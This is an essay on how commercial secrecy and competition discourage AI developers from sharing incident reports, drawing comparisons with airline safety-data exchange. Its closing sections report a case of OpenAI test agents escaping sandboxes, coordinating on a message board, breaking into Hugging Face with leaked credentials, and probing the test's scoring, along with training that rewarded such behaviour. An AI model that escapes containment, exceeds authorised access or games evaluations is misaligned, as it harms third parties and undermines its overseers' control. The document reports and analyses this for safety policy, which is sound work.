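# Commercial secrecy and competition as barriers to sharing AI incident reports

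## What an AI incident report is and why a rival would want to read it

An artificial intelligence (AI) incident report describes an occasion when an AI system caused harm or did something its operators had not authorised. A useful report explains what happened, why, and what the developer changed afterwards, so that other developers can avoid the same failure. People who want AI companies to exchange these reports often point to airlines, which share safety data with one another and do not use their safety records to win passengers.

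Two airlines that fly the same aircraft lose little by telling each other about a faulty part, because another company made it and will probably have to replace it for both. An AI developer's failure occurs in a product that it alone built, and the readers best able to use its report are engineers at rival companies trying to beat that product. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and were unsure whether the aviation programmes would suit AI. They argue that competition between developers may inhibit voluntary reporting, and that the harms of AI cut across more industries and involve more parties than aviation incidents do.

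Models from different developers may share the same vulnerability, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out, so one company's failure can be a warning about another company's product. But a survey in *FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Competitive incentives are one possible explanation, but legal concerns or lack of effort could also explain the finding.

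A rival may read an incident report because it has the same flaw and wants to fix it. It may also want to learn how the other company trains its models, where they are weak and what is coming next. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that even routine disclosures about models in internal use could alert competitors to a new pre-training run (the long first stage of building a model) well before release. An incident report on an unreleased model might reveal such a run in its first line.

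### The basic terms

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what its operator had authorised. For example, a coding assistant might accidentally delete all of a company's code. An agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision) might enter another firm's server without permission, which is an incident even if the agent breaks nothing. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when a coding assistant issues a command to delete the code and an engineer cancels it in time.

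Official definitions vary a good deal, and whether the harmless break-in counts as an incident depends on the wording. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Under this definition, an event is an incident only if the AI system led to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard", and the break-in may well be one. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, so their definition probably includes it.

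Californian law would probably leave it out. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) obliges developers to report a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- death or injury that results when someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model;
- death or injury that results from a loss of control over the model;
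- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident;
- deception by a model against its own developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The break-in fits none of these unless the agent also deceived its developer in that way. But it would be covered by the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential exchange proposed in August 2026. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), SAFE members would agree to report any case in which an AI system accesses a third party's system without authorisation. Because definitions differ, a company's promise to report "incidents" commits it to very little until the term is defined.

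Any such scheme should include near misses because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and an estimate from elsewhere in medicine that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Nobody knows whether AI follows the same proportions. If it does, most of the lessons are in events that harmed no one, and outsiders will rarely hear of those unless the company tells them.

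A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Under the Californian law, a developer qualifies once it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

The safety lesson in an incident report is the part that another developer needs to prevent the same failure. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, think that a company can largely share this lesson and keep everything else secret. Under their scheme, a report to other developers would describe the hazardous use and leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing resources and data. They admit that safety information and commercially valuable information sometimes overlap, since a technique for making a model behave as intended is a safety measure and also part of what makes the product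 good. Wei and Heim are less hopeful, because the technical details that developers have been reluctant to share may be critical to learning anything from an incident.

Both positions seem right for different incidents. If an agent did damage because someone gave it the wrong password, the lesson has nothing to do with how the model works. If it cheated because its training had rewarded cheating, a report can't explain the cause without describing the training. Designers of reporting forms have faced the same difficulty. The OECD team started with 88 possible items, including ten about the system's data and inputs and fifteen about the model itself, and cut the list to 29, only seven of them mandatory.

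A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The American federal definition, in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers business, scientific, technical and engineering information in any form, so a training method can qualify if it meets both conditions. Since Congress amended the definition in 2016, the value must come from the information being unknown to "another person who can obtain economic value" from it, rather than to "the public". A competitor is the obvious example of such a person, so a report can worry a company's lawyers even if it goes to only one rival.

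### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* in May 2026. The issue brief distinguishes between the three terms in its title, which people use interchangeably.

Information sharing is a continuous exchange of safety knowledge among peers, sometimes including researchers and governments, and does not require an incident to prompt it. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a public authority after an event that meets set criteria, and is usually required by law. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it while it is still going on. The developer's technical, legal and security staff do most of this work, with help from outside lawyers, forensic consultants or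 government agencies in serious cases.

A company might write an incident report for its response team, send a version to a regulator because the law requires it, and choose to share a shorter version with its peers. Secrecy matters differently in each case. During the response, most readers work for the developer or under contract to it. When the law requires a report, the company can only argue over how much detail to include. Sharing with peers is voluntary, so fear of competitors can stop it altogether. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if participants expect it to bring regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability.

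The Forum concludes from this that near misses belong mainly in voluntary channels, and that sharing a finding with peers should not trigger a legal duty to report it. Both conclusions suit the companies that fund the Forum, since a broader duty would bind those companies. Part of the argument has independent support, though. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems in other industries rarely serve both learning and punishment, because people who expect a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. However, they do not rule out mandatory reporting of near misses, so long as it carries no penalty.

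### Who might read a report

The narrowest audience is the affected party, such as the customer whose code disappeared or the firm whose server the agent entered. That party needs to know what the system touched and when, but hardly anything about how the developer trained the model. The developer risks a claim for damages and the loss of a customer. It also loses control over how the incident is described, because an affected company can publish its own account.

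Peers are the other frontier developers, and the worry about sharing with them is entirely commercial. Kolt and colleagues expect developers to fear that competitors will exploit descriptions of new models or logs of real incidents. They also expect developers to worry about fairness, since a company that reports while its rivals stay silent takes a business risk that they avoid. Kolt and colleagues propose reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute reports receive any. This deals with free riders but does less for a company that has had more incidents than its rivals, or has merely looked harder for them, because it would still give away more than it gets. Six members of the Forum have nevertheless begun to exchange some safety information under an agreement of March 2025.

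A consortium collects incident reports from developers, looks for patterns and sends advice to others. SAFE would be a consortium of this kind, proposed by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other companies. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) argues that knowledge about AI incidents tends to remain inside the company where they happened. SAFE would take reports in confidence, notify the organisations affected and publish guidance that others could apply.

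A developer will look first at who else is taking part. The draft that Axios described invites AI developers, companies that deploy their models, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, with government agencies as "non-controlling observers". These include a frontier developer's customers, suppliers and competitors. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still recommends a dedicated sharing body for AI, but names antitrust concerns, liability and contractual constraints as barriers that need more work.

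The usual reassurance is de-identification, which means removing whatever shows which company or person a report came from. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes that insurers gather incident data to price AI risks, calls anonymisation "an eminently solvable engineering problem". But Kolt and colleagues think it may be difficult in some cases, because a reader could recognise the developer from the tests it ran. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, suggests replacing the narrative with fixed categories, each broad enough to hold a sufficient number of reports.

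Broad categories hide a company's identity well when thousands of companies report, but with perhaps half a dozen, the categories have to be so broad that readers learn little about safety. Even then, a reader who knows the industry may guess the name. Anonymity looks much more achievable for the many businesses that deploy AI models, which insurers would draw on, than for the few that build the most capable ones.

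Governments can demand more than any other reader. Kolt and colleagues would give officials information that they would withhold from competitors, including the architecture, computing power and training objectives of models still in development. Officials do not sell a rival product, so a developer's immediate fear is a fine or an investigation. Commercial secrecy still matters because officials may share the report, and the developer has to trust every office that receives it. California exempts critical safety incident reports from public-records requests, but officials may pass them to the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets.

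The public is the widest audience. Whatever a developer publishes reaches its competitors at the same time as its customers, investors and critics, so the developer fears for its reputation as well as fearing that it will help rivals. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only high-level summaries about internal models and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. They acknowledge that this cannot remove every risk, since a regulator who sees the details may dislike what the company has been doing. Summaries are also less useful to other developers, who may learn that an agent escaped its restrictions but not how it did so, which is what they need to know.

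Companies also have reasons other than commercial secrecy for this reluctance. Wei and Heim list fear of legal liability among the reasons that companies and individuals most often give for not reporting. An account of an unrepaired security flaw can also teach attackers how to use it, so even a company with no competitors has a reason to delay. The commercial motive is whatever reason a company would still have to withhold the report if it were immune from lawsuits and had already fixed the flaw.

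## How airlines came to share safety data and stopped selling on safety

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a small mountain 25 miles from Dulles International Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. Dennis Murphy, an airline pilot who recounts the case at Econlib, lists unclear charts and approach instructions among the causes. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. United's safety staff had spotted the problem and warned the company's own pilots, but TWA had no access to the warning, and there was no national system for sharing it.

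The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then set up a system that lets pilots and other users of American airspace voluntarily report hazards. NASA runs the system and removes identifying details from the reports. Because NASA does not regulate aviation, people who report their own mistakes have less reason to leave out the embarrassing parts.

### The American system

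Airlines hold far more information than volunteers can put into individual reports, and much of it comes from programmes that each airline runs for itself. In a flight-data programme, the airline collects recordings of routine flights and checks them for moments when an aircraft went outside normal limits, for example by banking too steeply. In an employee-report programme, pilots and other employees describe mistakes or hazards, and a committee from the company, the union and the FAA reviews their reports. These reports may explain why an aircraft did what the flight data shows.

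Two crashes in 1996, ValuJet 592 and TWA 800, killed 340 people and pushed the industry towards working together. In February 1997, a White House commission told the FAA to cut the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years, according to the official history published by ASIAS, the data exchange that US airlines now use. That autumn, government and industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). CAST studied the causes of accidents and agreed on remedies, called safety enhancements, that airlines and manufacturers adopt voluntarily.

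As accidents became rarer, CAST had fewer to learn from. In October 2007 the FAA and the industry therefore launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which searches everyday flight data for hazards that haven't yet caused a crash. ASIAS lists seven airlines among its founders, but *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, an article by MITRE, the research organisation that analyses the data, lists four.

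The rest of the industry soon followed. Rosenkrans (2011) reported in *No Turning Back* that 40 American airlines had joined after four years, and that analysts could draw on data from 7.7 million flights, 83,000 employee reports and 30,000 reports from air traffic staff. MITRE later counted 46 airlines, which together accounted for more than 99% of US airline operations.

Airlines also talk to one another directly at InfoShare, a conference where their safety staff meet the FAA twice a year and describe hazards they have met and what they did about them. Rosenkrans found that these conversations often confirmed patterns the analysts had already noticed, and sometimes raised problems nobody had looked for. Speakers can hardly be anonymous at a conference, so InfoShare probably depends more on trust among attendees than on hiding names.

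### One hazard, from the cockpit to the remedy

Airliners carry a terrain warning system, which sounds an alert when the aircraft appears to be heading for the ground. ASIAS's first study, in 2008, examined these alerts. Pilots thought some of them were wrong or too cautious, and according to MITRE, a crew that hears enough false alarms may stop reacting to real ones.

A single airline would struggle to diagnose this, because it might see a handful of alerts near one airport and be unable to tell whether its crews, the approach route or the equipment caused them. NBAA, the trade association for business aviation, similarly says that many of its members fly too little to generate enough data to understand their risks.

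To take part, an airline signs an agreement with MITRE rather than the FAA. The agreement gives MITRE's analysts access over a secure network to the airline's flight data and employee reports, with identifying details removed. The analysts combine the records of many airlines and add radar tracks, weather and air traffic procedures. For the terrain study, this let them compare the alerts with the conditions in which they occurred and work out what triggered them when the aircraft was in no danger.

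An executive board of members from airlines, unions, manufacturers, trade associations and government approves the analyses, so airlines do not have to trust MITRE to choose its own subjects. CAST receives the results in aggregate form. It can learn that a particular approach produces many false alerts, but not which airline's pilots heard them.

CAST adopted three safety enhancements on terrain warnings in 2009, the first it based on ASIAS data. MITRE describes the remedies from its studies as a mix of new airspace procedures, redesigned cockpit equipment and extra training. Manufacturers commit to the design changes, and airlines commit to upgrading aircraft and retraining crews. ASIAS then monitors the data to see whether the remedy works. In one example from Rosenkrans, CAST had encouraged pilots to abandon landings that began badly, and the monitoring showed that this needed further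 improvement.

The airline gets the findings early, and since 2010 it has also been able to compare its own performance with a benchmark that ASIAS calculates from all participants. An airline with twice the typical rate of some event would know it had a problem, but not which competitor was doing better, and it could not use the figures to embarrass anyone.

A reader of Murphy's article asked why a selfish airline would not simply collect everyone else's lessons and keep its own to itself. Another replied, "How would you know if they did (are)?" ASIAS does little to exclude free riders. The FAA official in charge told Rosenkrans that airlines outside the exchange still received most of what it produced, through InfoShare and the trade associations. Nearly all of them joined anyway, probably because sharing safety data gives competitors so little advantage. A record of a false terrain alert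 can help another airline prevent accidents, but it is almost no help in luring passengers away from the airline that shared it.

De-identification makes it harder for analysts to match one record with another. The participants did not agree until 2015 to let ASIAS combine different kinds of data flight by flight. ASIAS says that change made possible a 2021 study of irregularities in the radio signals that guide aircraft to the runway. By 2015, airlines had been sharing data for eight years, and they may have needed that long to become comfortable with it.

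### What protects the data

If an airline shares its records, the FAA might punish it, a journalist or lawyer might obtain the records, or a competitor might exploit them. Different rules address each of these risks.

*State-Industry Data Collection, Analysis and Information Sharing for Aviation Safety*, a 2019 paper that the United States, Singapore and an airline trade body submitted to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, lists principles common to ASIAS and similar exchanges in Europe and Asia. Participation is voluntary, sensitive information stays confidential, and nobody may use the data for punishment or any purpose other than safety. American regulations support part of this by committing the FAA not to use data from an approved flight-data programme in enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts.

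Congress has restricted public access to safety information that people give the FAA voluntarily. Under 49 USC 40123, the FAA must not disclose such information if its administrator finds that disclosure would discourage people from providing it, that the information helps the agency do its job, and that withholding it is consistent with the agency's safety duties. The same restriction applies to any agency that receives the information from the FAA. A regulation, 14 CFR Part 193, sets out how the FAA designates information as protected and when it may still release it, for example for a criminal investigation.

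These rules also help against competitors, since a rival airline can file a public-records request just as a newspaper can. But the main protections against rivals are that the agreements limit what MITRE may do with the data and that other airlines see only aggregates. According to Rosenkrans, some people worried at the start that such limits would hamper the analysts. Four years later, the officials in charge said the limits had not stopped them from completing any study.

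### Did flying become safer because of it?

CAST reported in 2007 that it had exceeded its target, with a fall of 83% over its first decade. Supporters of data sharing often cite this figure, but the organisations involved describe it differently. ASIAS calls it a fall in the fatal accident rate, which counts crashes in which somebody dies, while MITRE calls it a fall in fatality risk, which would also depend on how many people on board were killed.

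Flying became safer in those years, but it is much less clear how much CAST contributed. CAST began just after a very bad year, and because fatal crashes are rare and irregular, some improvement was likely anyway. Safety had also been improving for decades. Airlines were replacing old aircraft, and a federal rule required them to fit better terrain warning systems by 2005. CAST supported some of these changes, which makes its own contribution harder to separate. There is also no comparison group to show what would have happened without CAST.

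The 83% fall came before ASIAS existed, so it isn't evidence about what happens when competitors share confidential records. In its first decade CAST worked mainly by studying accidents, about which a good deal was already public. The fall is still decent evidence that an industry can agree on remedies and carry them out together.

The case for ASIAS itself has to depend on particular hazards that it found and fixed. The ICAO paper reports that the last 22 safety enhancements CAST had adopted by 2019 all drew on information from voluntary programmes. This shows that CAST found the data useful, but not how many accidents the data helped prevent. Prevented accidents leave no record, and crashes were already so rare that even a very effective programme's effect on them would be hard to show.

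### The rule that airlines do not compete on safety

The airline norm is older than ASIAS, and nobody seems to have written it down as a formal agreement between airlines. *Gentlemen's Agreement* (Voss, 2010) described it as an understanding that airlines "will not speak ill of another's safety efforts". William Voss was then president of the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety body. His version is narrower than the usual one because it would let an airline praise its own safety as long as it didn't criticise a rival's.

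Delta Air Lines displays the message "We don't compete on safety" in its staff break rooms, along with a promise to share best practices and data with the rest of the industry, according to IATA's *Safety Leadership in Practice* (2026). This is one company's policy, and Delta could change it at any time. A written agreement between airlines would be firmer, but an agreement between competitors not to compete on something could draw antitrust scrutiny.

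Economists find the norm a little odd. Savage (2012), in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, begins with a standard model in which two airlines fly the same route and one is safer and more expensive. A passenger picks the safer airline if the value that he or she places on avoiding a crash is greater than

(difference in fare) ÷ (difference in the probability of a crash).

If the airlines are equally safe, they can compete only on price, which drives down their profits. If one is noticeably safer, each can charge more to the passengers who prefer it, and in the model both earn more as the gap widens. Airlines should therefore want to differ in safety as much as possible, but in reality large airlines in the same region have safety records that statisticians cannot tell apart.

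Savage's main explanation is that passengers cannot tell which airlines are safer. Crashes are too rare to show which of two good airlines is safer, and even experts don't know exactly how a given training or maintenance budget affects the risk. An airline that spent more on safety would find it hard to convince passengers that its higher fares bought them any.

The model also suggests that a truthful safety advertisement would be worth little. Savage cites an estimate that the risk of death on an airline from a traditional first-world country was about one in 14 million per flight between 2000 and 2007. If one airline could halve that risk, the difference would be one in 28 million, so a passenger would have to value their life at $28 million to pay even one dollar more for the ticket. Many people dread air crashes far more than the odds justify, and some of them might pay. But most airlines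 give up very little revenue by following the norm.

Advertising safety could lose airlines money. Savage notes that the industry regards it as "somewhat unseemly" to boast of a better crash rate, and that reminding people of crashes may put them off flying altogether. Research from Taiwan partly supports this. After a crash, the airline involved lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months, and the other airlines also temporarily lost about 5% of theirs. Airlines that lose passengers after a competitor's crash have a selfish reason to help that competitor avoid accidents.

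The norm against selling on safety is weaker where passengers can see a difference between airlines, or think they can. Savage thinks safety clearly plays a part in competition on long-haul routes served by airlines from both rich and poor countries. The risk of death per flight was about one in 800,000 for airlines from the least safe group of countries, about seventeen times the first-world figure. Elsewhere, airlines hint at safety, for example by advertising how experienced their mechanics are.

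Open breaches of the norm against selling on safety are hard to find, and the best-known one was by an aircraft maker. *The Aviation Industry Can't Give In to the Temptation to Compete on Safety* (Aboulafia, 2020) describes a 1999 Airbus advertisement for the A340, a four-engined jet that was losing sales to Boeing's twin-engined 777. In it, Airbus showed a jet over a stormy ocean and told readers that above the Pacific "you want to be in the middle of four engines". The airlines that Airbus hoped to win as customers were deeply annoyed, understandably, since many of them flew passengers across oceans on two engines.

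A milder case came in spring 2020, during the pandemic, when Frontier Airlines planned to charge passengers $39 to keep the seat beside them empty. It dropped the plan after an outcry. Many people thought the airline was selling protection from infection, though it could have described the fee as a charge for comfort.

After describing the gentlemen's agreement, Voss argued that it might have to end. Many leading airlines did far more than regulations required, and a competitor that did only the minimum could undercut them. Regulators could not easily raise the minimum because flying was already so safe that a new rule seldom passed a cost-benefit test. He wanted the industry to set higher standards jointly and in public, and to name the airlines that refused to meet them.

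This seems to me the best argument against the norm, and the research that Savage reviews provides some evidence for it. Among small and medium-sized American airlines between 1957 and 1986, less profitable companies had more accidents. An airline in financial trouble can save money on maintenance for years before anything goes wrong. Passengers won't notice, and under the norm the competitors who might notice won't tell them. But Voss's proposal would not require anyone to publish the data in ASIAS. An industry could publish who meets a standard and still keep the incident reports confidential, so the norm can be separated from the exchange of data more easily than people tend to assume.

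### Where aircraft makers differ

Aircraft makers compete on their designs and may withhold safety information about them, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a new version of the Airbus A320, and an important selling point was that pilots who already flew the older 737 would need little extra training. It had flight-control software, called MCAS, that could automatically push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and most pilots learned that it existed only after a MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. Another crashed in Ethiopia five months later, and the two accidents killed 346 people.

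More sharing between airlines could not have filled this gap before the first 737 MAX crash, because the airlines did not have the information. ASIAS studied the plane in 2019, when the hazard was already known, looking for cases in which the part of the tail that controls the nose had moved by itself. An exchange of flight data can detect a design fault once it has shown up in service, but the maker may know about the design years earlier. Manufacturers have seats on the ASIAS board and help to fix problems that airlines find, but this is a smaller commitment than volunteering problems of their own. A company that builds its own AI models is more like Boeing than like an airline.

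### Data that nobody acted on

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter collided with a regional jet that PSA Airlines was flying for American Airlines, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since 2001, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates such accidents.

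Its chairwoman, Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gave Congress a long account of the warnings that had accumulated beforehand:

- Airline pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024.
- Radar data for two helicopter routes showed 348 occasions since 2018 on which a helicopter and an airplane came within 500 feet of each other.
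- Cockpit collision-avoidance systems ordered pilots to take evasive action about 15 times a month within ten nautical miles of the airport.
- An automated FAA system recorded helicopters and airplanes within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month.

ASIAS could have used the last two sources, but nobody there was actively monitoring them. PSA belonged to ASIAS and reviewed reports from its own pilots, but it had no access to the radar data or the FAA's automated system. The Army had never joined ASIAS. Many helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had been setting off alarms in airliners. One operator changed its procedures when it found out.

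The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to almost all the relevant data. Its automated system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but the reviewers, who were largely checking whether anyone had broken a rule, classified none of them as a near midair collision. Controllers at the airport knew the airspace best and had understood the danger for years. After a near miss in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or removing the helicopter route, but the FAA did not act. It also refused to mark the dangerous spots on the pilots' chart, saying that "hotspots" was a term for traffic on the ground.

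Pilots had reported, airlines had shared, and the records were in government systems, so commercial secrecy had little to do with this. The probable cause, as quoted by the aviation news site AVweb, includes the FAA's failure to review "helicopter routes and available data". ASIAS can help with this kind of risk when someone requests an analysis. In 2022 its analysis led directly to a new approach path for one of Denver's runways, intended to keep arriving aircraft further apart, although this followed a decade of work on the problem.

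The collision also exposed a weakness in relying on aggregate data. A de-identified total can show that an airport has too many close calls, but an operator can't learn from it that its own helicopters are causing them. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA promptly notify everyone involved in a near miss, while they can still find out what happened. It also wants a public database of close encounters and their locations, which anyone could consult without belonging to ASIAS.

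## What the details of an AI incident tell a competitor

Some parts of an AI incident report are as harmless to share as an airline's record of a false terrain alert, but others describe how the developer builds its product. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The reports on that incident contain plenty of both kinds of detail.

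### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software vulnerabilities. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and should have had no contact with the internet or other agents. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking so that it could measure the models' full capabilities.

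The agents could still install software packages through a shared internal service. OpenAI says in its technical report, published on 26 August, that the agents found flaws in this service, left messages for one another in it and used it to reach the internet. There they found publicly accessible login credentials of Hugging Face users. Between 11 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face's production systems, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code.

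Many of the agents probably had no honest way to pass. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their improvised message board.

OpenAI did not notice the break-in at the time. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity by its agents. On 20 July they connected this activity to the attack and told Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public a day later.

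An internal team had seen earlier warning signs in late May, when an agent used a message board and agents reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. A week later the agents' activity knocked the package service offline. OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service. It rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

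### What became public and what OpenAI kept back

OpenAI's first announcement about the Hugging Face breach gave competitors information about an unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quoted the company as blaming a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it was already selling, and "an even more capable" pre-release model. A competitor could reasonably have expected OpenAI to launch the second model, but in August OpenAI described it as a research prototype that it never meant to release. The prototype was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI also disclosed that a different internal model, which attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, belonged to the same family as Astra, its next product.

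Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave more detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on the research prototype and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

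OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from their report. To protect its intellectual property, it held back:

- some context about how it had trained and used the research prototype;
- some quantities, such as how much computing budget particular agents had;
- most of the agents' reasoning in its original wording, since the investigators' private report quoted over 100 passages and OpenAI let them publish thirty;
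- details of the resets that sometimes returned an agent to an earlier state.

Even an agent's name could be sensitive. One of the main organisers appears in the report as "PHASEONE[big]" because OpenAI removed the second half of the name the agent had chosen for itself. The missing half probably showed the agent's budget, which was much larger than that of the agent whose work it took over.

Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. But the seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI to answer did not include how the behaviour arose in training. In late July, according to the technology news site The Decoder, METR had argued that investigations of this kind should above all examine what motives drove the agents and how training and deployment had produced those motives. The investigators don't blame secrecy for the omission, and they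 may have had too little time, but the answer would have been unusually valuable to a rival.

They also admit to worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and say this influenced some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their findings. Even an honest investigator has a reason to be accommodating when access depends on the company.

OpenAI could not control all the information released about the incident, because Hugging Face published its own technical account. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was working out what it could do. Whenever an incident has a victim outside the company, the developer has to plan for the possibility that the victim will publish a report the developer's lawyers cannot edit.

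### The report, field by field

The table divides an incident report into eight parts. The last column gives a rough judgement of whether a developer could share the safety lesson from each part without giving a rival anything useful. These judgements would differ for another incident.

| Part of the report | What a rival learns | Safety lesson | Can the two be separated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity and release status | That a new model exists, its rough scale, and whether a launch is near | Whether the failure could affect models already in use | Yes. "An unreleased model" is usually enough |
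| Capability shown | How far ahead or behind the developer is | How strong containment needs to be | Hardly, because the capability is the warning |
| Training data and reward | Which abilities the developer trains for, and how | Which rewards taught the unwanted behaviour | Only in part |
| Test environment | Which tests the developer runs, and on what scale | Which broken tasks and shared services to look for | Mostly. The scale can stay secret |
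| Safeguards in force | Which protections the developer relies on | Which protection was missing or failed | Mostly. A report can name a filter without explaining how it works |
| Logs and reasoning traces | How the model solves problems, in a form that could help to train another model | What the agents were trying to do | In part, by paraphrase |
| Detection time | How good the developer's monitoring is | Which warnings to act on | Yes |
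| Fix | Where the developer is putting its effort, and what did not work | What to change | Usually for security, seldom for training |

Detection time is the easiest detail to share without helping a competitor, because knowing that OpenAI's staff investigated an alert in June and let the test continue does not help anyone build a better model. It is also among the most embarrassing details to share. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), published the day the technical report came out, led with the signs OpenAI had missed or failed to act on. A company that withholds its detection dates is protecting its reputation and should not call them trade secrets.

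Much of the information about the test environment is also safe to share. The package service was a JFrog product running on OpenAI's computers, so other companies using it could have the same flaws. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog and helped check the repairs, which other customers could then use. The finding about unsolvable tasks is also useful to others, because any developer that uses ExploitGym can look for them without knowing how many agents OpenAI ran or how much computing power each one had.

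OpenAI later tested what the safeguards in its ordinary customer set-up would have done. It found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Another developer can learn from this without seeing the instructions. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it suggests that the product customers buy is much safer than the models in the test. Nobody outside the company seems to have checked the figure.

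OpenAI describes its security and monitoring fixes more specifically than its training fixes. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds worrying behaviour in a model's reasoning, and it expects them to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30. For training, it lists intentions, such as making its models more honest and discouraging them from exploiting weaknesses in tests. A competitor could copy the alert procedure immediately but could do very little with the training list, even though better training might prevent the behaviour and an alert can only detect it.

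A full account of the training fix would have to include what OpenAI tried that failed. Other safety teams would want this information, which lawyers call negative know-how, but it can be a trade secret because it lets a competitor avoid methods that don't work.

### Training and reasoning traces

OpenAI was less cautious about revealing details of its training than it was elsewhere. It describes a task in which an agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could test but not read. The agent found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and received a reward, which reinforced the behavior. In another task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its tools could not set one. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time anyway, and the model was also rewarded in cases like this.

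The lesson of these examples is that a developer may be teaching an agent to break out if it sets tasks the agent can't complete with the tools it has and rewards the agent for completing them. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the research prototype. But its graph covers only "some part of training", and the examples don't show how much of the behaviour came from faulty tasks and how much from deliberately training for persistence. A rival that also trains for persistence would need to know this before deciding what to change. The lesson of OpenAI's 2025 postmortem on a sycophantic ChatGPT update was also about the training signal.

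A developer can paraphrase reasoning traces and keep most of the meaning, as the investigators did when OpenAI limited their quotations. The traces are difficult to share for a different reason, because they may change the explanation of the whole incident. OpenAI says its agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues, who examined about 1,300 transcripts, concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

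The agents worked out within hours how to generate the correct answers. They kept going because they believed the scoring system would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had never installed such a check, so the agents could have handed in the answers and passed. A developer that heard only OpenAI's explanation might hide the answers better, which would not have removed the motive the investigators found.

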